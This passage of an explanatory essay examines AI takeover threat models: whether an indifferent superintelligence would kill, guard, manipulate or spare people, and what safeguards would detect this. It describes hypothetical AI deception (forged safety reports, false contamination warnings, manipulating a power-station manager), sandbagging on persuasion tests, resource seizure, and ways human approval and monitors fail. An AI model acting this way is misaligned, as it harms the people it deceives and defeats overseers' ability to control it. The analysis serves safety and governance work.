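One reader replied that the AI could monitor people by giving each person several superintelligent guards, which would take little energy to run compared with what a human body uses. A body uses about 100 watts. If each person's guards used the same amount, guarding 8 billion people would take 0.8 terawatts, or about 4 percent of the energy that people use now. Today's AI chips use far too much power for this, since a single one can draw around 1,000 watts. But the AI would need the guards only once it was strong enough to ignore people in other respects, and it would need similar systems to protect its factories anyway.

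Another reader suggested that the AI could destroy people's technology instead of killing them, since eight billion people without technology wouldn't build a rival any time soon. The reader admitted that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to stay alive. Attacking only the factories that make advanced chips would do much less harm, since the world fed about seven billion people before the current AI boom began.

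A third objection is that the likeliest source of a dangerous rival to a superintelligence would be its own work on a successor, since it would be much better than people at building new superintelligences. An AI could face both dangers at once, as one reply pointed out, but the danger from people would shrink as the AI pulled ahead of them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares, thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, while a very powerful one could protect itself from them with almost no effort.

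Soares's argument is therefore strongest for a short period, when an AI can kill people but can't yet control what they build. During much of that period it would probably still need their work, which is a reason not to kill them. But the replies don't show that the AI would choose the milder policy. If it gives no weight to people's lives, it will choose whichever policy takes fewer resources and is more likely to work, and a small difference in either could determine its choice.

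Even under the milder policy, people would live under permanent guard and wouldn't be allowed to do some kinds of research.

### Would it want what they live on?

The usual counterexample to Svedic's argument is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Svedic dismissed it, arguing that Earth is probably not a very good place to make paperclips. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would always prefer to have one more paperclip, so it would use Earth as well as the rest of the universe, unless using Earth put paperclips elsewhere at risk.

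Soares makes the same point about the energy stored in living things. The Sun has vastly more, but an indifferent AI could use both, and it would burn plants and animals if that yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground gives about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day. On that estimate, the AI would gain only ten days' worth of sunlight, once, but that would be enough if it saw no reason not to burn them. It might also want the cleared ground for solar panels.

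The argument assumes that the AI's wants have no limit. An AI with limited wants might stop long before it reached anyone's farm, and Svedic could be right about such an AI.

But he would have to be right about every powerful AI, since any that stops expanding leaves the remaining land and energy to those that don't. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if several AI systems hold power and only some want to expand industry quickly, the expansion will happen unless the others fight it or agree with them on limits. An AI content with one data centre would have little reason to protect a town from the other AIs.

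### Would it damage their surroundings?

An AI could make Earth too hot for people without taking anything they use. Nearly all the energy that machines use, including computers, ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate how much an Earth-like planet warms as a technological civilisation uses more energy. The same physics applies to machines that run themselves.

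Earth's temperature is stable when it radiates as much energy into space as it takes in. The energy it radiates increases with the fourth power of its temperature, so a small rise in temperature gets rid of a good deal of extra heat. If q is the extra heat as a fraction of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and T is its average surface temperature before the extra heat (288 kelvin, or 15°C), the warming is

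ΔT = T × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1].

Extra heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would therefore raise the temperature by 288 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1), or about 0.7 degrees. Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre on average, so 1 percent is 2.4 watts. People's energy use now adds about 0.04 watts, so they would have to use 60 times as much energy to cause 0.7 degrees of warming in this way.

Balbi and Lingam also discuss how much warming life could stand. Their formula gives the amounts of heat in this table.

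| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Compared with present energy use | Warming | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 times | 0.7°C | About half as much warming as people have caused so far |
| 9% | 500 times | 6°C | Species die out across the world as ecosystems collapse |
| 18% | 1,000 times | 12°C | Large regions become too hot for people and most other mammals |
| 72% | 4,300 times | 42°C | Earth begins to lose its water |

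These temperatures are probably too low because the formula leaves out changes that warming causes in the atmosphere. Balbi and Lingam tested it on a forecast for the United States and western Europe, and it gave 0.36 degrees where detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54. The extra 2.4 watts in the first row is also nearly as much as the 2.7 watts they cite for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

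In the second version of the power station story, the system builds its own plant in the desert and leaves the operators alone. A 300-megawatt plant would produce far too little heat to affect the climate. But if the system doubled its energy use every year, it would reach the first row of the table after about 22 years. The warming would pass 6 degrees about three years later, and 42 degrees about three years after that. People who had lived beside the machines for two decades without harm would have little time to react. Annual doubling is an assumption, and shortages of material might slow the growth, but that would only delay the problem.

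The table applies to nuclear power and fossil fuels, which release heat that would otherwise stay stored in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only because they are darker than the ground and reflect less light back into space. According to Balbi and Lingam's formula, ideal panels would add 30 percent as much heat as a reactor with the same output. But real panels that averaged 50 watts per square metre would have to cover about 24 million square kilometres to supply 60 times the energy that people use now. That is more than two and a half times the area of the Sahara, so a system that used solar panels to avoid the heat would be more likely to need the land that people live on.

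If an AI's computers heated the Earth, people would reach their limit long before the machines did. Six degrees of warming could destroy the ecosystems that people depend on, but a chip that normally runs at 70°C would only need slightly better cooling. Svedic could reply that a machine that prefers the cold would move its computers into space before Earth got hot. It probably would move them at some point, because it could keep adding radiators there, but it might not do so in time for people. And if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for the light.

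Greenblatt and Christiano both take damage of this kind seriously. Christiano thinks industrial by-products are a much more plausible danger than the loss of sunlight. He is most worried about conflict between powerful AI systems. A few days' delay would hardly matter to AI systems as a whole, but a single system that delayed could lose a large share of the resources, so none could slow down to protect the climate without risking that loss.

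Greenblatt expects that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. For an actual takeover by misaligned AI, he puts the chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity at about 25 percent, and the chance that it would kill everyone at about 15 percent. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The figures are this low mainly because he thinks an AI would probably care about people at least slightly, or have some outside incentive to spare them, so they don't apply to an AI that is completely indifferent.

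### Why an indifferent AI might still manipulate people

Indifference is about what an agent values. What it does also depends on what else it wants and on the methods open to it.

People who care nothing for ants still deceive them. Ant bait is a slow poison mixed with something sweet, which the workers take for food and carry back to the nest. Householders use it because it is easier than hunting the ants one at a time. The only reason people don't try to deceive rivers is that it wouldn't work. Deception does work on people, who act on what they read and hear, so an indifferent AI that wanted them to do something might find that a false message was the easiest way to get them to do it.

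In the invented power station example, the system never gave any weight to the operators' welfare, yet it switched from manipulating them to ignoring them once robots could replace them. Knowing that a system is indifferent therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will manipulate people or ignore them.

An indifferent AI could also go back to manipulating people. After ignoring them for years, it might discover that a laboratory was close to building a rival. It could attack the laboratory, but sending the regulator a forged report that the project was unsafe might be easier. Or its industrial plant in the desert might expand until it reached the operators' town. It could drive them out by force, but a convincing false report that the water supply was contaminated might empty the town within a week.

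## What it would cost an AI to spare people

An AI that neither needed nor feared people might still leave them alive if doing so took almost none of its resources. Some enthusiasts for faster AI development go further and argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no reason to touch Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with about $170 billion, won't give $77 to a stranger who asks for it. That $77 is the same fraction of his fortune as Earth receives of the Sun's light.

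### The price in sunlight

The Sun shines equally in every direction, so Earth's share of its light is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. If R is Earth's radius (6,370 km) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million km), the share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only this much energy if it could let through exactly the light heading for Earth, but ordinary collectors can't be so selective. Because Earth orbits the Sun, collectors that never block Earth's sunlight must leave a gap all the way round. If the Sun were a single point and the collectors were as far from it as Mercury is, the gap would have to be about 4,900 km wide and would let through about one part in 25,000 of the Sun's output.

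But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and such a narrow gap would let through less than 1 percent of the sunlight Earth normally gets. The gap would have to be about 860,000 km wide to keep the whole Sun in view from Earth, and the AI would lose about 0.7 percent of the Sun's output. The collectors would also have to be light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold them in place, because anything in a free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit on every lap.

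Collectors in free orbits could instead move aside, or turn edge-on, whenever they came between Earth and the Sun. Only about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the collecting area would be out of use at any moment. But this would need constant upkeep. If the AI lost interest, broken collectors would drift across the face of the Sun and Earth would slowly darken.

| How Earth keeps its light | Share of the Sun's output given up | The same share of $170 billion |
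|---|---|---|
| The AI lets through only the light heading for Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion | $77 |
| Collectors move aside | 1.4 parts in 100,000 | $2.3 million |
| Permanent gap, if the Sun were a point | 4 parts in 100,000 | $7 million |
| Permanent gap for the real Sun | 7 parts in 1,000 | $1.3 billion |

The AI could bring the price back down towards $77 by catching all the light and using mirrors to send Earth its usual share. People could also survive on much less than that share. As Yudkowsky points out, their bodies need less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food would take far more.

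These figures come from geometry, and they don't show whether an AI would spare people. Yudkowsky argues that a low price is no reason to buy something. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but his wealth explains very little about whether he wants to. Even if he spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

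Readers disputed the comparison when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and another put the total at about $100 million. A third thought the comparison was wrong because people would be asking to keep something they already had, not asking a stranger for a gift. This reader imagined Arnault taking over a company that earned its founder $77 a year and building it into his whole fortune. If the founder then asked for a pension of $77 a year to avoid starving, the real Arnault would probably agree. But his motive would be fairness, gratitude or concern for his reputation, so this objection works only if an AI would have a similar motive.

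### The price in time

To spare Earth, an AI would also have to keep most of its heat-producing industry elsewhere, which would slow its early growth. Christiano, in a comment under Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

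Neither of them derives the figure, but a simple model shows how the delay could be so short. If an AI's industry doubles every month, and avoiding Earth halves the industry it starts with, the AI will always be one month behind where it would have been. If the industry doubled only once a year, the AI would be a year behind. Christiano thinks people who expect much faster growth should expect a delay of only hours or days.

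A patient AI would lose very little by waiting a month. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and a probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach only those now within about 17 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens this distance by about one light year, which reduces the reachable volume by about 3 parts in 17 billion. In a month, the AI would therefore lose about 1.5 parts in 100 billion of everything it could ever reach. This agrees with Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth and Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth.

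But not every AI would be so patient. An ordinary investor might treat a year's delay as a loss of 3 percent. An AI that did the same would count a month's delay as a loss of about one part in 400. It would lose more than 100 million times as much by sparing Earth as the patient AI would.

How much an AI would lose by delaying depends on the rate at which galaxies move out of reach, the month, and, by far the most, the AI's patience. The rate comes from physics, but the month is a guess about how fast industry could grow, and the AI's patience is a guess about its motives.

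### Would people have anything to sell?

An AI might spare people, even at some loss to itself, if it got something in return. A common reply is that people don't trade with ants, but Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this misunderstands why they don't. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops and checking for smoke inside walls. She roughly estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day. For $5, it could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which is probably less than a cleaner would charge.

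Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. A homeowner would happily put a plate of honey in the garden if the ants would leave the kitchen in return, but can't make them the offer. AI systems can already talk to people, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

This is a good objection to the comparison with ants, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to trade. Grace accepts that ants can do many things people can't, whereas an AI might eventually be able to do everything people can. People would then be less useful to the AI than ants would be to people who could talk to them. Grace suggests that even someone with no useful skills could offer to get out of the way.

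That offer is useful only if it takes the AI fewer resources than removing people by force would. It is also hard to enforce, because the AI could stop providing what it promised once people have left, just as a householder can stop putting out food once the ants have left the kitchen. An AI could also trick people into leaving and give them nothing.

Someone else might compensate the AI for sparing people. Greenblatt suggests that civilisations elsewhere in the universe might care about people and offer the AI something in return for keeping them alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains to sell to aliens. Nobody knows whether any such buyers exist.

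### Comparative advantage and horses

The economist David Ricardo made a more formal argument for trade in the early 19th century. He showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should concentrate on the goods in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning those it can produce by giving up less of other goods than its partner would. This seems to imply that people will always have something worth selling to a superintelligence.

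They might, but they could still starve. In an invented example, a person can do either of two jobs for an AI.

| One day of a person's work | Electricity a machine would use to do the same work |
|---|---|
| Inspecting parts | 0.5 kilowatt-hours |
| Designing circuits | 0.01 kilowatt-hours |

1. Machines can do both jobs. But a person saves the AI 50 times as much electricity by inspecting parts as by designing circuits, so the person's comparative advantage is in inspection.
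2. The AI gains from hiring the person at any wage worth less than 0.5 kilowatt-hours a day. If it pays 0.4, it saves 0.1.
3. A person with no other income also gains, because 0.4 is better than nothing.
4. At 100 watts, a human body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Even if machines could turn electricity into food without any waste, the wage would buy only a sixth of the food the person needs.

The wage can't rise above 0.5 because the AI would then use a machine instead. In Ricardo's example, each country has a fixed number of workers, so using more of them to make wine leaves fewer to make cloth. But an AI can build another machine whenever that is cheaper than hiring a person.

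In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) finds a similar ceiling on wages in a model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Workers eventually earn no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. But wages stay above zero because computing power stays valuable, and on average they are higher than before the AI arrived. Workers' share of total income still shrinks towards nothing because almost all the growth goes to the owners of computers.

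Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a gloomier conclusion because it includes resources in fixed supply, such as land. New technology may raise wages for many years, but it can't improve forever. Once progress slows, each extra AI worker adds less to output while competing for the same land. Land could then become so expensive that a person's wage no longer buys enough food to live on. Epoch AI guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

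Restrepo's model contains no land, which largely explains the difference. If food became as cheap to produce as computing power, people could live on modest wages. If food still needed scarce land that machines could also use, those wages might not be enough to live on.

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their living in this way. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, sets out the objection, though he thinks human labour will keep its value. Horses must have had a comparative advantage over engines in something, yet their numbers collapsed. Yudkowsky says that feeding a horse enough hay to live on isn't always profitable. Soares adds that horses survive today mostly because some people enjoy having them.

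*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Ricardo's theory never applied to horses. The theory says trade leaves both sides better off than they would be alone, so it assumes that each can refuse to trade. Horses couldn't refuse because people owned them. A superintelligence that could force people to work, or simply take what they had, wouldn't have to offer them a deal that left them better off.

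Unlike horses, people can own things. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people can also earn income from investments. Someone whose labour was worthless could live very well on shares in the companies that owned the machines.

This works only if the AI respects property, and it might gain a lot by not doing so. The world farms about 2,000 square metres of land for each person. At an average of 50 watts per square metre, solar panels on that much land would produce 2,400 kilowatt-hours a day. The inspector saves the AI at most half a kilowatt-hour. The AI would have to pay a high rent for the land if the inspector's property rights held. Without those rights, it would gain thousands of times more by taking the land than by employing the inspector. Yudkowsky makes the same point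 about the conquest of the Americas, where Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans but could gain more by taking their land.

Contracts that people make with an AI while it still needs their help have the same weakness, because the AI may have no reason to honour them later.

### A slight concern for people

An AI that cared about people a little would be more likely to respect property and keep promises. Christiano thinks the possibility that an AI would care this much matters far more than the resources it could gain by killing people. If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources or less, even a very weak preference for or against their survival would determine whether it spares them.

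Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as preserving the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in.

We have some reason to expect similar concern from an AI. As Thorstad argues, systems trained on human writing may pick up human scruples, and developers also reward them for being considerate. Christiano adds that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it through many plausible routes. It's hard to be confident that none of them would happen.

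The same messy process could also leave an AI with other faint preferences. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its resources to protecting weaker beings wouldn't give another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He means a concern that would survive after the AI had become extremely capable and had thought through what it wanted. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They consider an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might:

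- grant every wish, until someone wishes for humanity to be destroyed
- count nearly all living things as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms
- copy people's brains into a simulation, where the first person to master it becomes a permanent dictator

An AI's preferences would also affect each other. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even people who love nature might remove its most agonising parasites if they could. An AI that was fond of people might similarly want to change them in some ways. *Niceness is unnatural* adds that human kindness depends on many details, which would probably be different in a very different kind of mind.

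These arguments give more reason to doubt that the future will be good than to doubt that people will survive. Several of the imagined futures are horrible, but people are still alive in them. Soares doesn't count it as survival if an AI replaces people with an improved imitation, and he is mainly concerned with what becomes of the universe, not with whether a few billion people live on in a corner of it. Christiano is mostly asking whether an AI would kill people. Both could be right, because it may be fairly common for AIs to care enough about people to leave them alive, even if it is very difficult to get an AI to care about them in exactly the right way.

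Greenblatt puts numbers on the second possibility. He guesses that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive in about 85 percent of cases, whether from its own concern or because someone else would reward it. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at around 20 percent, for three main reasons:

- The AI might be impatient.
- Several AIs might be racing each other.
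- The AI might never get round to it, as people and organisations rarely get round to their tiniest priorities.

This leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 percent, that a slight motive exists and is enough. One reader of his notes accepted the outline of the argument but couldn't put the chance of even slight concern above 10 or 15 percent. Using 15 percent instead of 85 lowers the result from about 70 percent to 12 percent. Nobody can check either estimate the way they can check Earth's share of sunlight, because there is no way to measure the motives of a system that doesn't exist yet.

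How little an AI could care about people and still spare them depends on how patient it is. Suppose it gives people's survival a billionth of the weight it gives everything else. If it is patient, it would accept a month's delay to spare them, because it values their survival 60 times as much as what it would lose by waiting. If it is as impatient as the investor, it would need to care about people 2.5 million times as much to accept the same delay.

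An AI would also have to give up more to spare people if they resisted. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would passively let an industrial boom kill them, and he expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. An AI with only a slight concern for people might give up a little sunlight for them but not tolerate attacks on its factories.

Even an AI that was willing to make some sacrifice to keep people alive might choose the way that required the least. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans and destroy the rest of life on Earth while keeping people in a shelter.

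## What each picture implies for warning signs and safeguards

People who would rather not rely on an AI's slight concern for them need to detect danger early enough to stop it. The warning signs depend on whether a powerful system would manipulate people or do without them.

| | If the system manipulates people | If the system is indifferent and bypasses people |
|---|---|---|
| What the harm would look like | People approve things they would have refused with a clear view of the facts | Machines take the land and energy people live on, or damage their surroundings |
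| What people could see beforehand | Claims that fail when someone checks them, advice that keeps favouring the system, growing attachment to it | Rapid growth in the power, chips and robots that AI systems control, and fewer jobs that need a person |
| Who could stop it | Anyone with authority whom the system hasn't won over | Governments and the owners of power, factories and land, while they still control them |
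| Which safeguards would help | Independent checks, separate reviewers, limits on private contact, persuasion tests | Limits on physical resources, off switches that work, staff who can run essential services unaided |

### Why human approval is a weak check

Organisations that use AI often keep a "human in the loop" by requiring a person to approve the AI's riskier actions. This can work well against honest mistakes, which don't adapt to the person checking for them, but a manipulative system adapts to the approver it is targeting. The system at the power station spent months learning what would make the manager agree.

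Approval can also become weaker without manipulation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the abilities overseers need. Someone working with an AI agent has to do their own job, follow what the agent is doing and keep granting it permission. After enough requests, people stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

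Skills also fade without practice. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself, because developers train AI systems on people's feedback, and weaker overseers give worse feedback.

This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and some of the evidence is preliminary or comes from users' own accounts. It doesn't show how much oversight has declined in any particular workplace. But decades of research on automation have described the same basic problem, which would make manipulation easier. For example, an operator who no longer knows how to forecast demand can't tell when the system has skewed its forecast to justify a new power line.

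Keeping a person in charge in name only may even make matters worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

### Checks that don't rest on one person's judgement

A personal rule, such as never approving anything until the next day, gives some protection. An organisation can go further and arrange its decisions so that winning over one person isn't enough.

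One safeguard against manipulation is to check the system's claims separately from its arguments. If the system claims that a new line would pay for itself in four years, a checker who never talks to it can work this out from the station's meters and accounts. The system can't charm someone it has no contact with, although it could tamper with the records if it has access to them. This check catches false claims but not selective ones, so somebody also has to look for facts the system left out.

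Another safeguard is to use several reviewers. Suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of persuading any one reviewer to approve a harmful project, and that the outcomes for different reviewers are independent.

- If three reviewers must all agree, its chance falls to 0.5³, or 12.5 percent.
- If two out of three are enough, its chance is still 50 percent.
- If it has a 70 percent chance with each reviewer, a majority vote raises its chance to 78 percent.

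Requiring everyone to agree therefore gives much better protection than a majority vote, but it also blocks more good projects. If each of three reviewers independently approves a good project 90 percent of the time, all three approve it only 73 percent of the time.

Reviewers are rarely so independent, since an argument that persuades one engineer will often persuade another. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the system has found an argument that works on everybody, and that otherwise it has a 37.5 percent chance of persuading each reviewer independently. It then persuades a single reviewer half the time and all three reviewers about 24 percent of the time. Adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 20 percent. A reviewer with different training and interests therefore adds more protection than several extra reviewers who think alike.

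Reviewers should write down their decisions and reasons separately, then compare them. If they confer before deciding, the system could win over the most respected reviewer and let that person persuade the rest. But keeping them apart permanently would help a system that tells each of them a different story. Reviewers should also form a view before they see the system's advice, because people agree with an AI more readily when they hear its answer first. This only partly protects them, because the analysts in Anthropic's experiment often changed their minds even after settling on an option.

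Limits on private, long-term contact would make it harder for a system to study people and earn their trust. An organisation could rotate staff, have a second person read the conversations, or erase the system's memory of individuals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for another reason, to keep overseers alert. But rotation also removes the people who know the station well enough to recognise bad advice. If the staff change and the system keeps its memory, the system will eventually have more information about the station than anyone who works there. Researchers also don't know how much contact is too much, since the longest experiment described earlier lasted only a month.

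Some manipulation is visible only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct a single AI report while developers look for errors that build up over many reports, and a compliance officer makes sure the hospital meets its legal duties. At the power station, each piece of advice might look sensible to the operator, but someone who reviewed a whole year of it might notice that nearly all of it led to more electricity for the data centre.

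### Testing persuasion before release

Before releasing a model, developers can also test how well it influences people. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of AISI argues that such tests need randomised trials with human participants. Gausen explains that software can recognise a persuasive argument in a model's reply, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it and what that person already believed.

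Google DeepMind (2026) describes a trial of this kind. Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two AI groups, labelled "explicit steering" and "non-explicit steering". Afterwards they measure the participant's attitude again, along with behaviour. They want to know both how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

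Rare manipulation is hard to find by sampling conversations. If researchers see none in 300 conversations, they can be 95 percent confident only that it happens in fewer than about 1 percent of conversations. A model that holds a million conversations a week could still manipulate people in up to about 10,000 of them. If it targeted only the most susceptible 2 percent of users, as one did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a sample of 300 people would include about six of those users. A capable model might also recognise the test and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging.

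Some warning signs may appear outside the laboratory first. Linch observes that people in persuasion-heavy industries use AI about as much as other office workers, and much less than software engineers. If sales teams and lobbyists began to adopt AI as quickly as programmers have, that would suggest AI persuasion had started to work well in practice.

### European rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when these techniques distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and when this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 separately bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting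 people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim of the techniques or just their effect, so a company can't escape it merely by showing that it meant no harm. But the ban would be hard to apply to the power station. A regulator would have to prove that the manager would otherwise have refused the line, and that approving it was likely to do significant harm. If the system had used only true statements, the regulator would also have to show that the system's methods were manipulative, and philosophers disagree on that question. The ban can give companies a reason to test and monitor their products, but the threat of a fine gives a misaligned system no direct reason to avoid manipulating people.

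The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The code treats harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code covers manipulation of important decision-makers as well as large populations, so it comes closer to the station manager's case than rules about propaganda do.

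### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a level at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and can reasonably be expected to cause large-scale harm as a result. The company calls this threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

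The threshold covers misuse, meaning harm caused by people who use the model for their own ends. A model that manipulated people on its own initiative would fall under the part of the framework that deals with misalignment. The company also requires misuse safeguards only when it releases a model to outsiders. A model that persuaded the company's own engineers to give it more access would therefore not trigger the manipulation safeguards.

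Google DeepMind has added lower "tracked" levels, which prompt earlier action, for some risks but not for manipulation. It recommends only moderate security for a highly manipulative model, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for propaganda, but less so for a single conversation with someone who controls a power station.

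A post by a member of the research group GovAI, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement and for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. These criticisms apply to the whole framework, but especially to a threshold with words such as "substantially", which people could interpret very differently.

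### OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a severe risk. Its highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed this category. Under the new version, the company tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

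- there is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm
- tests can measure the relevant ability
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- the harm was not already possible without advanced AI
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, but not which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as ways to show where online content came from. It said it would deal with the rest through its usage policies, investigations of misuse and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found a revised version of the Model Spec similar in substance to the old one.

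Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion partly requires a response from society, but he doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from studying it. He objects that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks it isn't ready to track but wants to understand better.

OpenAI's reasoning fits political propaganda better than it fits a misaligned system. Voters can correct a false belief before the next election, but an engineer who gives an AI control of a computer network may not be able to regain it. OpenAI kept part of this concern in a research category that covers long sequences of independent action, including deceiving people when a plan requires it.

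OpenAI again listed manipulation as a major risk in May 2026, in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules. This framework defines severe harm much more broadly, to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It divides the other three major risks into tiers of increasing danger, but not manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

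Monitoring has the advantage of covering real people making decisions that matter to them. It is well suited to finding a network of fake accounts that spreads propaganda, but less likely to detect the manipulation of a manager who thinks a power line was his own idea and is pleased with the advice he got.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to a new model's hacking ability and another model's break-in at Hugging Face, neither of which had much to do with persuasion.

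### What to measure if indifference is the danger

A system that intends to build its own plant in the desert doesn't need to influence the operators. It could give them honest, useful advice until the day it stopped needing them, and reading every conversation wouldn't reveal its plan. Persuasion tests would miss it too, because it might be very good at building robots without ever having learned to persuade anyone.

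The system's goals, its physical resources and how far society still depends on people would all be better guides to the danger.

Goals are the hardest to measure, because an indifferent system could describe itself as caring. Developers can also look for evidence in the system's internal activity. OpenAI now runs software that checks this activity at every token, or small piece of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Constantin reports that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed. The software can only catch what OpenAI has trained it to recognise, and it wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. If a company decides how closely to monitor a model by estimating its capabilities, it will monitor too little when its estimate is too low.

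Some company frameworks include abilities a system would need to bypass people. OpenAI's 2025 research categories include a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. In its 2026 document, the top tier for loss of control describes a model that can gain resources while people actively try to stop it. Google DeepMind tracks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. The GovAI post calls that definition vague and says it's unclear which tests would show that a model meets it.

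These levels describe what a model could do. Governments would also need to know what AI systems already control, such as how much electricity they use, how many robots they direct, and which mines and factories could run without human staff. The rate of growth matters as much as the amount. Suppose inspectors can first detect an AI-run industry when it is 1 percent of the size that would endanger people. It would reach that size in fewer than seven doublings, which leaves more than six years to respond if it doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month. Governments would therefore have to agree on limits and ways to enforce them before the growth begins.

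The third measurement is how much society would lose if people stopped working, and how much if the AI stopped. Researchers could track how many workers AI systems still need, as Cotra suggests. They could also track how much of national income and tax revenue comes from human work, which would give early warning of the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

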